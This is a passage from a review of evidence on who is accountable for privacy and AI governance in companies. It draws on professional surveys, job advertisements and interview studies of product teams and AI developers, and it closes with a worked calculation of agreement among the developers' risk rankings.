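The security chief's share falls far too steeply to be due to chance. A likely reason is that small companies have fewer executives to choose from, while the largest can afford one just for AI. It is much less certain that the chief AI officer ranks above the chief information officer at the largest companies, because the lead is only about three people out of 73 respondents.

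Many companies also have a head of AI security, who protects AI systems from attack and misuse but does not necessarily govern how the company uses them. Among the largest companies, 65% have assigned this role, usually to someone with another leadership job. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, compares that with 9% of midsize companies and 6% of small ones, but those two figures count only dedicated posts. Hinton reports that another 38% of companies with revenue under $1 billion combine the role with another job. When combined roles are included, the figures are therefore 65% for the largest companies and 44% for the smallest.

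The two surveys also suggest that people tend to name their own part of the company when asked who leads AI governance. Of all 514 security chiefs, about 18% said the security chief was accountable for it and about 26% said the chief information officer. In IAPP's survey, security led at only 5% of organisations, IT at 17%, and privacy and legal departments together at 44%. Some of this gap may arise because IAPP asked about departments instead of executives, ran its survey at least several months earlier and reached different organisations. But people also see more of their own department's work on AI than of other departments' work, and may regard their own as the leader when colleagues elsewhere would not.

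### When no single executive is accountable

Between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance. Coker and Lagonsin (2026) give the lower figure as 14% in *CISOs lag on AI governance as board oversight trails*. Large companies are therefore no less likely than small ones to lack an accountable executive, even though they have more specialists and more formal structures.

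The answers do not fully support Hinton's conclusion that nobody holds the job at up to one in five companies. A company with no single accountable executive may have divided accountability between its heads of privacy and IT, or given it to a committee. Either arrangement can still satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, although it worsens the problem of many hands that he describes. Some security chiefs may also not know who is accountable, which would be a bad sign in a company where AI systems hold customers' data.

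AI committees are common among managers but less so on boards. In IAPP's survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation had a committee that dealt with AI governance, alone or among other subjects. Lagonsin reports that only 21% of the largest companies in the IANS and Artico survey, and 9% of the rest, had fully set up a board committee for AI ethics or responsible AI. Between 43% and 48% of respondents, depending on company size, said their company had no plans for one. A company without such a committee may still discuss AI at its full board or audit committee, so the figures do not show how many boards ignore the subject.

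When IAPP asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, 44% of respondents chose the absence of a clear mandate, well over twice the share of security chiefs who said that no executive was accountable. The samples differ, but the results are compatible, since a company can put an executive in charge of AI governance without giving that executive the power to refuse a project.

In IAPP's survey, the most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel, a company's top lawyer, in 23% of cases, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. Where IT led AI governance, 43% reported to the chief information officer. Someone who reports to the chief information officer may have to object to a project that their own boss wants. European law protects a data protection officer in this situation, but gives a head of AI governance no similar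 protection.

### How AI duties reach privacy staff

Privacy departments began taking on AI work before the 2024 survey. In 2023, the IAPP found that 57% of privacy departments had already taken on additional responsibility for AI governance. Another IAPP publication, *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024), found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had taken on at least one responsibility beyond their existing privacy job.

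Several companies described to IAPP how this happened. At the recruitment company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the possible legal effects of AI in 2018 and brought in IT. The legal and data protection department now runs AI governance. IBM gave the task to its privacy office, which adapted the program it had built to track privacy impact assessments. IBM later renamed the office to reflect its wider job. At the payments company Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams worked together for almost five years before the company combined them in a single AI governance program in 2022.

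These are the companies' own accounts, and IAPP chose them as examples of AI governance programs, so they are unlikely to include a failure. They do make the process easy to understand. Privacy staff already know which departments use personal data, and they can add questions about AI to their existing assessment form. But a department can end up responsible because it raised the issue first, without anyone deciding that it had the right skills or enough authority.

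Mastercard gives the clearest account of where decisions go next. Its council of senior leaders, jointly chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer, reviews any project that may be high-risk. This gives the chief privacy officer a say in senior decisions, although in Europe a data protection officer who jointly chaired such a council could have a conflict of interests.

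Job advertisements offer a partial check on the surveys, because employers write them to recruit people, not to impress researchers. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, used an automated tool and nearly 30 search phrases, such as "privacy analyst" and "data protection", to collect 2,254 US advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept only those with one of these phrases in the title and specific privacy duties in the description, which removed jobs that referred to privacy only in standard legal wording. After they also discarded incomplete texts, 1,143 advertisements remained.

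The most common title was privacy counsel, a company lawyer who specialises in privacy, with 59 advertisements, or 5% of the sample. It was followed by privacy analyst (48), privacy officer (33), privacy manager and privacy specialist (29 each) and privacy engineer (28). The researchers list 22 groups of similar titles, which together cover 538 advertisements, fewer than half of the sample. An engineer with a question about training data could not easily tell from job titles which colleague to ask.

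The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the advertisements, and 68 job titles contained "AI". Some of those titles, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance" and "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal", seem to add AI to an existing job. Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often build AI governance into existing privacy roles, which fits what privacy professionals told IAPP.

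The researchers also used topic modelling, in which software groups texts with similar wording and picks out the words that distinguish each group. AI was among the distinguishing words in three of the 18 groups, which the researchers labelled AI risk monitoring, AI legal governance, and data governance and management. Together these three groups contain about 10% of the advertisements. Half of all the advertisements mention AI, but in most of those outside the three groups, it's probably one item in a long list.

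The 51% figure may also overstate how many jobs involve work on AI, because it counts any advertisement that mentions the term, even if the employer is only describing itself as an AI company. The researchers read 100 advertisements to find terms they had missed, but did not measure how accurately their software identified AI duties. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison group, and advertisements for other jobs, such as accounting, may mention AI just as often.

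Some of the advertised jobs have little to do with privacy. One search phrase was "risk and compliance", and the results include a tobacco compliance officer. In one group of about 11 advertisements, the distinguishing words include "fiduciary", "estate" and "insurance". Yener and colleagues call this group data stewardship, but the jobs seem to involve managing clients' trusts and estates. A few irrelevant advertisements would not change the main findings, but they make small differences between job titles unreliable.

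Yener and colleagues searched for privacy jobs, so they would have missed any AI governance posts that employers advertised separately. They show that employers combine privacy and AI governance work, but not whether employers do this more often than they hire a separate AI specialist.

### From an advertisement to actual work

A job advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to find. The employer may hire someone without half the listed skills, change the job during recruitment or give the person hired different work. A company that advertises for a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance" may mainly need a lawyer to negotiate supplier contracts, with AI work to be done if time allows. Employers also copy standard phrases from one advertisement to the next. "Communication" appeared 1,030 times in the 1,143 advertisements, but the word does little to distinguish privacy work from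 other office jobs.

Job advertisements also leave out roles filled by existing employees. Randstad, for example, had no need to advertise the AI governance roles it gave to its own staff. The product managers and engineers who choose training data and decide what to log are missing too, because their job titles do not contain the word "privacy". Advertisements can therefore show that a company wants a privacy lawyer to advise on AI, but not whether its engineers will ask for that advice.

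They are more useful for showing which skills employers ask for. Only 107 advertisements mentioned privacy impact assessments, and 35 mentioned privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy. IAPP's certificate in AI governance appeared 16 times, compared with 373 for its best-known privacy certificate. Employers may assume that any privacy specialist can carry out an impact assessment, so the figure of 107 probably understates demand for that skill. Still, most of these employers mentioned AI but asked for little of the technical knowledge needed to judge, for example, whether a model has memorised customers' details.

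Experience requirements give a rough idea of rank. Yener and colleagues found that 35% of the advertisements asked for four to six years of experience and 29% for one to three years. Many of the people hired will be able to write an assessment but will probably have to persuade someone more senior to delay a launch.

### Staff, money and board support

People responsible for privacy in AI also need time for the work. For *State of Privacy 2026*, ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals from its own community worldwide. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they had too few technical privacy staff, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance staff.

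The fall in the median from eight to five is large for a single year. It may mean that companies cut their teams, but it could also mean that more people from small organisations answered in 2026. The answers about budgets also suggest cutbacks, however. 43% of respondents said that their privacy budget was too small, and 36% called it appropriate. Half expected a cut in the next 12 months, while 22% expected an increase.

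Of ISACA's respondents, 65% found their job more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress was rapid technological change, which 71% mentioned, up from 63% the year before. ISACA does not attribute this only to AI. But the respondents' most common obstacle was managing the risks of new technologies, and their most common skills gap was technical expertise. Giving these teams AI duties adds to the kind of work they feel least prepared for.

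Boards appear to support privacy more in principle than in their budgets. In a separate summary of the same survey, ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of respondents thought their board gave privacy adequate priority. Half of all respondents nevertheless expected a cut to the privacy budget, as did 61% of those with little or no confidence that their organisation could keep sensitive data private. ISACA presents the higher figure as a sign that cuts damage privacy, but people in badly run organisations may also be more pessimistic in general.

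IAPP's respondents were just as dissatisfied with their AI governance budgets. 64% said the budget was insufficient for their organisation's obligations and goals, and only 18% said it was sufficient. Just 10 of the 671 respondents expected to need no more AI governance staff in the next year. Professionals rarely tell their own association that they have enough staff, so these answers are better evidence of how people feel than of how many staff an organisation needs.

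IAPP also asked what made AI governance hard to carry out, and the answers match the three barriers of awareness, motivation and ability. Lack of understanding of AI was cited by 49% of respondents, and the same share cited lack of understanding of the organisation's legal obligations. About a third mentioned their budget, and 21% said that the wish to use AI had taken priority over data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. The last answer is the most revealing for privacy, because training and extra staff will not help much if managers have already decided that the product needs the data.

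### Why the sources give different answers

| Source | Basis | Date of data | Main subject | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | More than 670 people, 45 countries and territories | Spring 2024 | Departments that lead AI governance | Sells privacy and AI governance certificates; its partner sells AI governance software |
| ISACA | More than 1,800 privacy professionals | Published early 2026 | Staff, budgets and support for privacy | Sells a privacy certificate |
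| IANS and Artico Search, as Hinton reports | 514 security chiefs | 2025 and 2026 | Executives accountable for AI governance | Sell security advice and recruit security executives |
| Yener and colleagues | 1,143 US job advertisements | June to August 2025 | What employers ask of privacy staff | None apparent; the researchers work at a university |

Professional surveys miss the organisations where responsibility for privacy is probably weakest. A company with no privacy specialist is unlikely to have an employee who belongs to IAPP, and one with no security chief cannot appear in the IANS and Artico results. IAPP asked its members worldwide 74 questions for the 2025 survey behind its *Organizational Digital Governance Report*, and those who finished probably care more than average about governance, which would narrow the sample further. A larger sample would not remove this bias, because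 it would contain more of the same kind of respondent.

IAPP surveyed individuals but reports many of its results as shares of organisations, so a bank may be counted five times if five of its employees answer. Companies in North America also made up 65% of the sample, compared with 24% for Europe, where legal requirements for the privacy role are much more specific.

Small changes in wording produce large differences in survey results. In the 2024 survey, 22% of privacy departments had primary responsibility for AI governance. Yener and colleagues cite another IAPP finding from that year, that 55% of privacy departments were directly responsible for it. Both can be true, since several departments can share direct responsibility while only one has primary responsibility. The 55% figure is therefore more useful for judging whether privacy staff work on AI, and the 22% figure for judging whether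 they are in charge of it.

AI governance also covers more than privacy. A head of AI governance may work mostly on biased decisions, copyright claims or unreliable answers, and leave privacy to somebody else. The surveys' questions about leadership therefore do not show who decides how long a company keeps chat logs, or whether it may train a model on customers' messages. ISACA asked about privacy directly, but its findings on staff and budgets cover all privacy work, most of which may not involve AI.

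All four sources record arrangements, resources or expectations, and none measures whether anyone exercises the responsibility. IAPP counted AI governance committees, but not the projects they rejected or changed. ISACA comes somewhat closer, since 58% of its respondents said their organisation always or frequently practised privacy by design when building new applications. But these respondents were privacy professionals describing their own field, and each could decide what "practised" meant. It would be more useful to ask how often in the past year the person in charge had delayed an AI product over privacy, and whether anyone had overruled them. A company whose privacy committee approves every project could give the same answers to the existing surveys as one whose committee regularly stops projects.

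## Interviews with product teams: what counts as privacy work and what holds it back

Surveys and job advertisements can show which department leads AI governance, while interviews can show what a product team does when privacy conflicts with a launch date. People on these teams say fairly consistently that they do privacy work mainly because a law or company policy requires it, and that they tend to stop once they have met the requirement. Going further takes engineering time, does little for anyone's career and often looks like another department's job.

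Much of the evidence on AI teams comes from the 2024 study in which Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and applied the framework of awareness, motivation and ability. The interviews had taken place by September 2023, when Das (2023) reported on all 35 participants in a conference talk, *How Does AI Change Privacy?* The results therefore describe product teams less than a year after ChatGPT's release, or earlier. Recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or clothes, were the most common technology in the participants' products (14 people), followed by chatbots, language processing and predictive analytics (10 each).

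### How the researchers ran the interviews

Participants had to have experience designing or developing a consumer-facing AI product and to have joined discussions about its users' privacy. A product counted as consumer-facing AI if it trained on data about its users or made inferences from such data. The researchers found 18 of the 35 participants through university alumni networks, nine through social media and eight among their own contacts. The participants worked at 20 technology companies and five start-ups, mostly in North America and Europe. The most common roles were researcher (16), software engineer (13) and designer (13), and some people had more than one.

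The researchers held 31 interviews, one of them with five members of the same team. The individual interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants saw the questions beforehand so that they could answer without revealing company secrets, but this also gave them time to prepare presentable answers.

Each participant chose one product and described how the team had defined privacy for it, what had encouraged or discouraged privacy work, and which methods, tools and advice the team had used. The researchers did not list any AI privacy risks, because they wanted to hear how participants normally thought about their work.

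The researchers labelled passages in the interviews by theme. The first author worked through ten transcripts and drew up a list of labels with three colleagues. The first author and a second coder then labelled the same six interviews separately, settled their differences and divided the rest, checking each other's work as they went. The counts show how many people raised a theme but don't measure how much it mattered to them.

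### Risks that participants raised without prompting

Lee and colleagues sorted the participants' concerns into Solove's categories of privacy harm and found only five of them.

| Risk | Participants (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | 14 | Storing data safely and limiting which colleagues can see it |
| Identification | 10 | Removing names and phone numbers from customer service records before training a chatbot |
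| Exclusion | 4 | Deleting people's data when they ask or stop being customers |
| Surveillance | 3 | A workplace wellbeing product that could show an employer how long people work |
| Secondary use | 2 | Using a clothing service's customer data only to recommend clothes |

Most of these concerns would apply to any online product that holds personal data. Participants did not mention that an attacker might reconstruct training data from a finished model, or find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. They also did not discuss how hard it is to control what language models learn from web text, or what happens to consent when a company trains an existing model further for a new purpose.

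Insecurity ranked first among the risks in the interviews but was among the rarest in the incident taxonomy, where exclusion was among the most common. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that teams think first about data getting out of the company, while many recorded incidents concern what companies themselves do with the data.

The researchers conclude that participants had limited awareness of the risks that AI creates or worsens. They also suggest that the silence arose because companies' privacy procedures were not specific to AI, which seems at least as plausible. One technical lead, discussing how hard it is to satisfy privacy rules, pointed out that a harmless-looking zip code can reveal someone's race. He clearly understood that a model can learn sensitive facts from ordinary data, but described this as something engineers had to work out for themselves.

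### What motivates teams and what discourages them

Nineteen of the 35 participants cited compliance with regulations and company policy, the most common motive. Nine mentioned business interests. For example, a technical lead at a start-up saw privacy as a way to stand out in a crowded market, and a researcher on a customer service product had met worried clients whose support tickets dealt with sensitive personnel matters. Five participants spoke of social responsibility, and one said their team had dropped a product idea because users had not agreed to the new use of their data.

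The participants named more obstacles than motives.

| Obstacle | Participants (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 19 |
| Priority of features and user experience | 9 |
| Career incentives | 7 |
| Conflict with business goals | 7 |
| Worse model performance | 7 |
| Rigid compliance requirements | 6 |
| Little privacy education in the organisation | 6 |
| Another team is responsible for privacy | 5 |
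| Lack of power | 3 |

Some of these drawbacks are greater for AI than for other software. A model usually performs worse with less data or less detailed data, so a privacy measure can visibly damage the product. A job-matching company deleted the data of customers who had been inactive for a while, and its product director said this left the data scientists without a historical baseline. Teams also lost time waiting for a privacy team to approve a product proposal or give them access to training data.

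Privacy work can hurt the careers of the people who do it. A technical lead said that people who handled privacy properly finished less work and got promoted more slowly than their peers. An engineer said that the company rewarded fast delivery, which made privacy an afterthought. The benefits go mostly to users, who will probably never know which engineer protected them, and to the company, which may not realise that it avoided a scandal.

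Giving privacy to a specialist team can also weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. One software engineer said that the engineers did not really look at users' privacy because the company had a legal team for that. A company that appoints a privacy department to lead AI governance, as the professional surveys describe, can find that its engineers think less about privacy than before. Practitioners who tested the privacy tool *Privy* (2025) also felt little obligation to act unless a privacy expert raised a concern.

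Lee and colleagues classify lack of power as a barrier to motivation, since the framework has no category for authority. This affects their proposed remedies, which include educational games and a shared collection of good examples to improve motivation. Either might persuade an indifferent engineer, but neither would help a designer whose managers ignore objections, or change who gets promoted.

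The same obstacles exist outside AI. In *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 user interface designers who already advocated for privacy. They found five of them through articles the designers had published on the subject. Even these designers had little influence. Senior managers or clients made the final decisions, and the designers could not control what developers did with the data after the handover. One said that privacy "might be the first thing that goes" when a company looks for things to cut.

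Some of the designers found ways round this. A consultant told clients about a café that had demanded her phone number and then sent her a stream of text messages, and said people usually understood. Another designer wrote privacy principles into the design brief so that developers would have to take them into account later. These methods take little effort, but they depend on someone caring enough to use them.

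### How compliance starts privacy work and stops it at the minimum

In the study by Lee and colleagues, compliance is both the most common motive for privacy work and one of the obstacles to it. Because the company can be fined for breaking the law, it writes internal rules and sets up a privacy review. A team that fails the review cannot launch. Privacy work then has a deadline and a consequence, like any other part of the project, so it can compete for time with features that customers will see. One engineer said that the team did not do privacy work by choice, because the company always enforced it.

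Regulation can also help practitioners get funding. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, cites several studies in which practitioners used the risk of breaking the law to gain support for responsible AI work, which covers fairness, safety and transparency as well as privacy. The argument works best in organisations that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

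But a team that starts privacy work because of a review can also stop once the product is approved. After that, more privacy work no longer brings the launch closer and instead delays the next feature, and anyone who wants to do more must argue for it without a rule to point to. A lead designer who did this said colleagues replied that the product already met the requirements. A technical lead said that his team thought about grey areas but did not impose extra rules on itself.

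The minimum requirements therefore matter a great deal, and in these companies they were mostly not specific to AI. A team could pass its review by storing data securely and obtaining consent, without anyone asking whether the model had memorised customers' messages.

This is often due less to the law than to how the company interprets it. The GDPR requires safeguards that suit the risks of the particular processing, which is an open-ended duty. A company that turns this duty into a fixed list of questions gives its engineers a task they can finish, but completing the list does not necessarily mean they have complied with the law.

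Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw how people treat such lists when they do not care about the purpose. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. A dedicated team there produced templates, training and step-by-step instructions for responsible AI. One data scientist completed only a template's section on data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study dealt with responsible AI in general and covered a single organisation, but its evidence is valuable because the researchers watched people at work as well as interviewing them.

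People seem to take compliance more seriously when they can see its purpose. In a workshop described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), software developers sorted regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated requirements highly when they could see a benefit for users or themselves, as with human oversight or performance monitoring. The paper warns that people who experience compliance as box-ticking will treat it that way. This would help explain the data scientist's behaviour, since tracing data sources was the only task on the form that she found useful.

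Product teams sometimes do more for privacy than regulations require. One of the designers whom Yao and colleagues interviewed had worked closely with a business analyst and a legal team on privacy impact assessments, several years before the GDPR took effect. Those discussions persuaded the designer to go somewhat beyond the regulations. In another designer's case, by contrast, a question about a cookie consent banner went up to senior management, which told the team to do only what was necessary.

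Lee and colleagues would like companies to judge privacy work by its process as well as its outcome. A team would compare several designs early, ask users and others how they weigh usefulness against privacy, and report what it had learned. This could make teams consider risks that no list contains. But a team can write such a report after making all its decisions, as happened with the templates completed for clients. A reviewer would need to see the report while the design could still change and have the power to reject it.

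The privacy protection a compliance-led team provides also depends on the law it follows. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams*, interviewed 27 people who worked on devices such as home cameras and smart speakers. They stressed legal compliance and carried out routine reviews. But Chinese data laws typically put national security before individual privacy. Participants described situations in which law enforcement could obtain users' data despite a company's internal safeguards, so a team could follow every rule and still leave its users exposed to the state.

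### A product that derives from an approved one

One data scientist in the study by Lee and colleagues worked on a recommendation system that built on a mature product. The data scientist said the team seldom discussed users' privacy, partly because so much of the work was derivative. When the company added a different kind of AI feature, the discussion started again. Lee and colleagues treat this as an example of practitioners avoiding privacy work because an earlier product had already passed its review. However, the data scientist's quoted words describe only infrequent discussion and do not mention a skipped review.

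This reasoning could go wrong. Suppose a clothing shop's privacy team approves a system that recommends clothes based on past purchases. The product team later uses the same model and data to guess which customers are pregnant, so that the shop can advertise maternity wear. The code has hardly changed, and the team could honestly call the feature a derivative of an approved product. But the shop is now inferring something about its customers' health, which they did not expect when they bought clothes. In Europe, the shop would need to reconsider its legal basis for using the data and probably carry out a new impact assessment.

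Many real incidents follow this pattern, including more than half of the secondary-use cases in the incident taxonomy. A new model built on an old one can also inherit some of its privacy risks, and the consent people gave for the first model may not cover the second.

Relying on an earlier approval still makes sense in many cases, because reviewing every small update from scratch would leave privacy specialists less time for new products. But the product team decides which updates are small, often without privacy training and with a deadline approaching. A company could let teams rely on an old approval only if the data, purpose, recipients and inferences have all stayed the same. The maternity feature would then need a new review, because two of the four changed.

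Five of the 35 participants described informal judgements of this kind. A researcher who built tools for improving machine learning models saw little risk because the team often used artificial test data, and this judgement may well have been correct. The study relied on interviews and did not examine the products, so it cannot show how often such judgements were wrong.

### Why training, checklists and advice seldom fitted AI

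Privacy training was the most common form of help that companies gave their staff, mentioned by 18 participants. It was usually compulsory, and employees took it when they joined or at regular intervals. A software engineer said the training offered "nothing but a general concept." Eleven participants wanted better education on the rules and designs relevant to their own work. A product director had met colleagues whose misunderstanding of the GDPR or California's privacy law was affecting their designs.

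For more specific advice, eleven participants consulted privacy or legal experts, and nine used internal documents, such as examples of how other teams had presented their terms of service. Both methods require practitioners to know what to ask. An engineer who has never heard of memorisation will not ask a lawyer about it, and a lawyer who knows little about models may not bring it up.

Three participants used software that checked for privacy problems during development, and three used checklists or review forms. One tool prompted engineers to say whether a piece of code touched user data. This can help catch a careless database query, but an engineer who loads a model from an outside supplier could truthfully answer no, even if the model has memorised thousands of email addresses.

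AI products can also be too complicated for any one person to judge. Four participants found it hard to follow data through all the systems and models that might use it. A researcher on machine learning tools said that data collected for one purpose could affect two others, and that probably nobody knew every model involved. Nine participants struggled to apply general privacy requirements to their own product. The lead designer who had argued for more protection worked on computer vision, where few colleagues had answers. She made her own decisions and could not compare them with other companies' decisions. The paper's title comes from her remark that she did not know whether her team was doing good or bad.

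Four participants asked for a checklist for assessing their own products. A data scientist imagined using one to certify that a dataset contained no locations, email addresses and so on. Such a checklist would be easy to use, but it suits databases better than models, which can infer a location from other details. It would also give teams another minimum at which to stop. A single checklist is unlikely to satisfy both the practitioners, who want to know when they have done enough, and the researchers, who want them to keep looking for risks.

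### How far the counts can be trusted

Only two participants counted as raising secondary use, but the count covers only what people said when they defined privacy for their product. At least one of the other 33 clearly knew about the risk, because three people in the paper describe dealing with it: the engineer at the clothing service, the participant whose team dropped a product idea for lack of consent, and a product director who checked suppliers' privacy policies.

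People may also leave out a risk because it doesn't apply to their product. Someone who builds a clothing recommender has little reason to mention fake pornography. To separate ignorance from irrelevance, a researcher could first ask an open question and then show participants a list of risks. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, used this approach.

The choice of participants probably biases the results in the other direction. Everyone had taken part in discussions about users' privacy, so the average AI practitioner may know less than this group. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other, so the numbers don't measure how common ignorance is in the industry. They do show that 35 people with some experience of privacy work could describe it at length without mentioning the main ways a trained model leaks data.

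The evidence on obstacles is somewhat stronger, because participants were describing their own work and needed little technical knowledge to do so. But they may have found it more comfortable to blame the promotion system than to admit indifference. The study also has no comparison group of teams with different incentives, so it cannot show that rewarding privacy work would produce more of it. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed are a useful check, because many had no special interest in responsible AI. Their behaviour suggests that teams outside the interview sample do less privacy work than those in it.

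### Teams that build with language models and agents

Newer studies mostly agree about incentives and responsibility, although they cover more than privacy. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI at work or were building it into products. They also surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, about half of them in the United States. Google funded the research.

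Several of the managers assumed another team was dealing with responsible AI. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool, because so many teams had to review a product before release. Another said promotions depended on shipping products. Earlier research had found that engineers and designers see product managers as the ones who decide ethical questions, but the managers themselves said they mainly upheld standards set by their superiors. The problem of many hands can therefore begin before anything has gone wrong, when an engineer leaves a privacy issue to a product manager, who leaves it to an executive, who may never hear about it.

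In the survey, considering and protecting data privacy was the most common of eight responsible practices, reported by 47% of respondents. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had tested one by trying to make it misbehave. Respondents whose employers offered clear incentives were significantly more likely to report six of the eight practices, but privacy was not one of them.

Incentives may still matter for privacy work. The odds of reporting it were about 1.5 times as high where incentives existed, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. The survey item was also easy to meet. Smith and colleagues note that a manager could meet it by reading a supplier's terms of service, and some respondents may only have avoided pasting customer data into a chatbot. People can do either without permission. Testing a model for memorisation is closer to an audit, which takes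 specialists, time and a manager's approval, and in the survey, audits were strongly associated with incentives. Leadership commitment was associated with all eight practices, including privacy.

Agents, which use software tools and carry out several steps on their own, make responsibility harder to divide. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks of their agents. Lee also led the 2024 study, which used the same framework. Both studies had 35 participants, so their counts are easy to compare.

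| Theme | AI practitioners at 25 companies, privacy only | IBM developers of agents, all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance as a reason to act | 19 | 11 |
| Extra engineering work | 19 | 22 |
| Conflict with business goals or priorities | 7 | 10 |
| Worse performance | 7 | 12 |
| Responsibility lies elsewhere | 5 | 15 |

The table is not evidence of a trend, because the IBM developers all worked for one company and discussed every kind of risk, from wrong answers to deleted files. Compliance may have come up less often because no law deals with an agent that is slow or unreliable. Some agreement was also likely because the researchers reused the same framework and so asked both groups about similar things. The study by Smith and colleagues is better confirmation, because a different team asked different questions and still heard about promotion and misplaced trust in colleagues.

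Developers at IBM raised privacy but generally ranked it behind risks to the product itself. Fourteen mentioned that an agent might leak personal data or company secrets. One prioritised keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always worried about it. Business interest can therefore partly substitute for compliance, but only for data that a paying client cares about, because strangers whose details appear in the training data have no such influence.

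Protecting privacy also has a more obvious drawback in an agent. Limiting the data and tools an agent can use makes a leak less likely, but one developer complained that it also makes the agent less useful. Removing names from a training set may slightly reduce a model's accuracy, whereas cutting off an agent's access to customer records may prevent a team from building the feature it planned.

IBM had assigned responsibility. It had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time, and IAPP presents its privacy office as an example of AI governance. Even so, 15 of the 35 developers described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their job. One said regulation was not really their concern because they were "the tech guy." Another team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did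 not consider a priority. The team had no authority to order a fix, so it looked for workarounds.

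## Interviews with AI developers: which privacy risks and protections they recognise

Lee and colleagues asked practitioners about privacy without showing them a list of risks. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked 25 technical AI developers in Europe an open question about risks, then showed them lists of risks and protections. The developers knew most of the protections and could discuss most of the risks. But they disagreed about which risks were most urgent, and few could point to a real system that used the more advanced protections.

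### The developers and the lists they saw

The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers approached more than 150 people on LinkedIn, which led to 17 interviews, and found the other eight participants through personal contacts and referrals. Fourteen participants worked directly on AI systems, and 11 added AI features to other products. Fourteen had at least ten years' experience with AI, and 13 had a doctorate. Eleven worked in Germany. Three were senior privacy engineers. The average AI developer probably knows less about privacy than this group.

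Three of the paper's six authors work at Google, which also paid for part of the research. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), which led the project, lists Google as a partner. Google sells AI systems, so it has an interest in how regulators see their risks. The paper warns that regulation could be premature while the industry has no agreed standards, and could force developers into poor solutions. This is the researchers' own conclusion, though it may be right. The developers most often wanted clearer rules, standards or guidance, which 14 of the 25 mentioned.

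The lists came from published research. In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2024) describe a first version, which they drew from 12 surveys of the field. The final version used 13 and had five kinds of risk:

- **Data management:** collecting and storing large amounts of training data.
- **Memorisation and leakage:** a model repeating parts of its training data.
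- **Unintended downstream usage:** reuse of people's prompts or information about them, for example to build profiles or train a model further. This is a form of secondary use.
- **Adversarial inference and inversion:** deliberate attacks on a model, for example to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.
- **Misuse via harmful applications:** using AI to do harm, for example with deepfakes.

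In the first version, the data management category also included lack of consent and improper sharing with third parties, but the description that developers read before ranking the risks mentioned neither. The first version also had legal and ethical categories, which the interviewers left out of the ranking and discussed separately. The ranking therefore gave developers little opportunity to say that their own company's decisions were the greatest risk.

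The paper does not report how many developers named each risk before seeing the list, so the open question is less useful than it could have been. Participants had also received the interview questions in advance. Many could repeat well-known examples of memorisation from recent research, whereas Lee and colleagues' practitioners had not raised the subject. This difference doesn't show that awareness had grown, because the European group was more technical and was prompted about memorisation.

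The developers thought many of the risks were old ones that AI had made worse. Ten gave as a reason that AI was now easy to use, including for people who did not understand what happened to their data, and ten cited more capable models. One explained that a web crawler could have gathered the same data ten years earlier, but there was no incentive to collect it because no model could have used it.

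### How far the rankings agree

Each developer ranked the five risks by urgency, with 1 as the most urgent. The table shows how many developers gave each risk each rank.

| Risk | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Rank sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 68 | 2.72 |
| Data management | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 69 | 2.76 |
| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 75 | 3.00 |
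| Unintended downstream usage | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 81 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial inference | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 82 | 3.28 |

The averages are close together, and three risks tie for the most first places. Klymenko and colleagues conclude that there was little consensus, but report no statistical test. The calculation below uses their counts but is not theirs. It gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 0 when there is none and 1 when everyone gives the same order.

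1. Add up the ranks for each risk. For misuse, this is (7 × 1) + (6 × 2) + (4 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (5 × 5) = 68. The other sums are 69, 75, 81 and 82.
2. Compare each sum with the average of all five, which is 75. The differences are −7, −6, 0, 6 and 7. Their squares add up to 170.
3. Work out the same figure for complete agreement. If all 25 developers had given the same order, the sums would be 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125, and the squared differences would add up to 6,250.
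4. Divide the first figure by the second. W is 170 / 6,250, or about 0.03.

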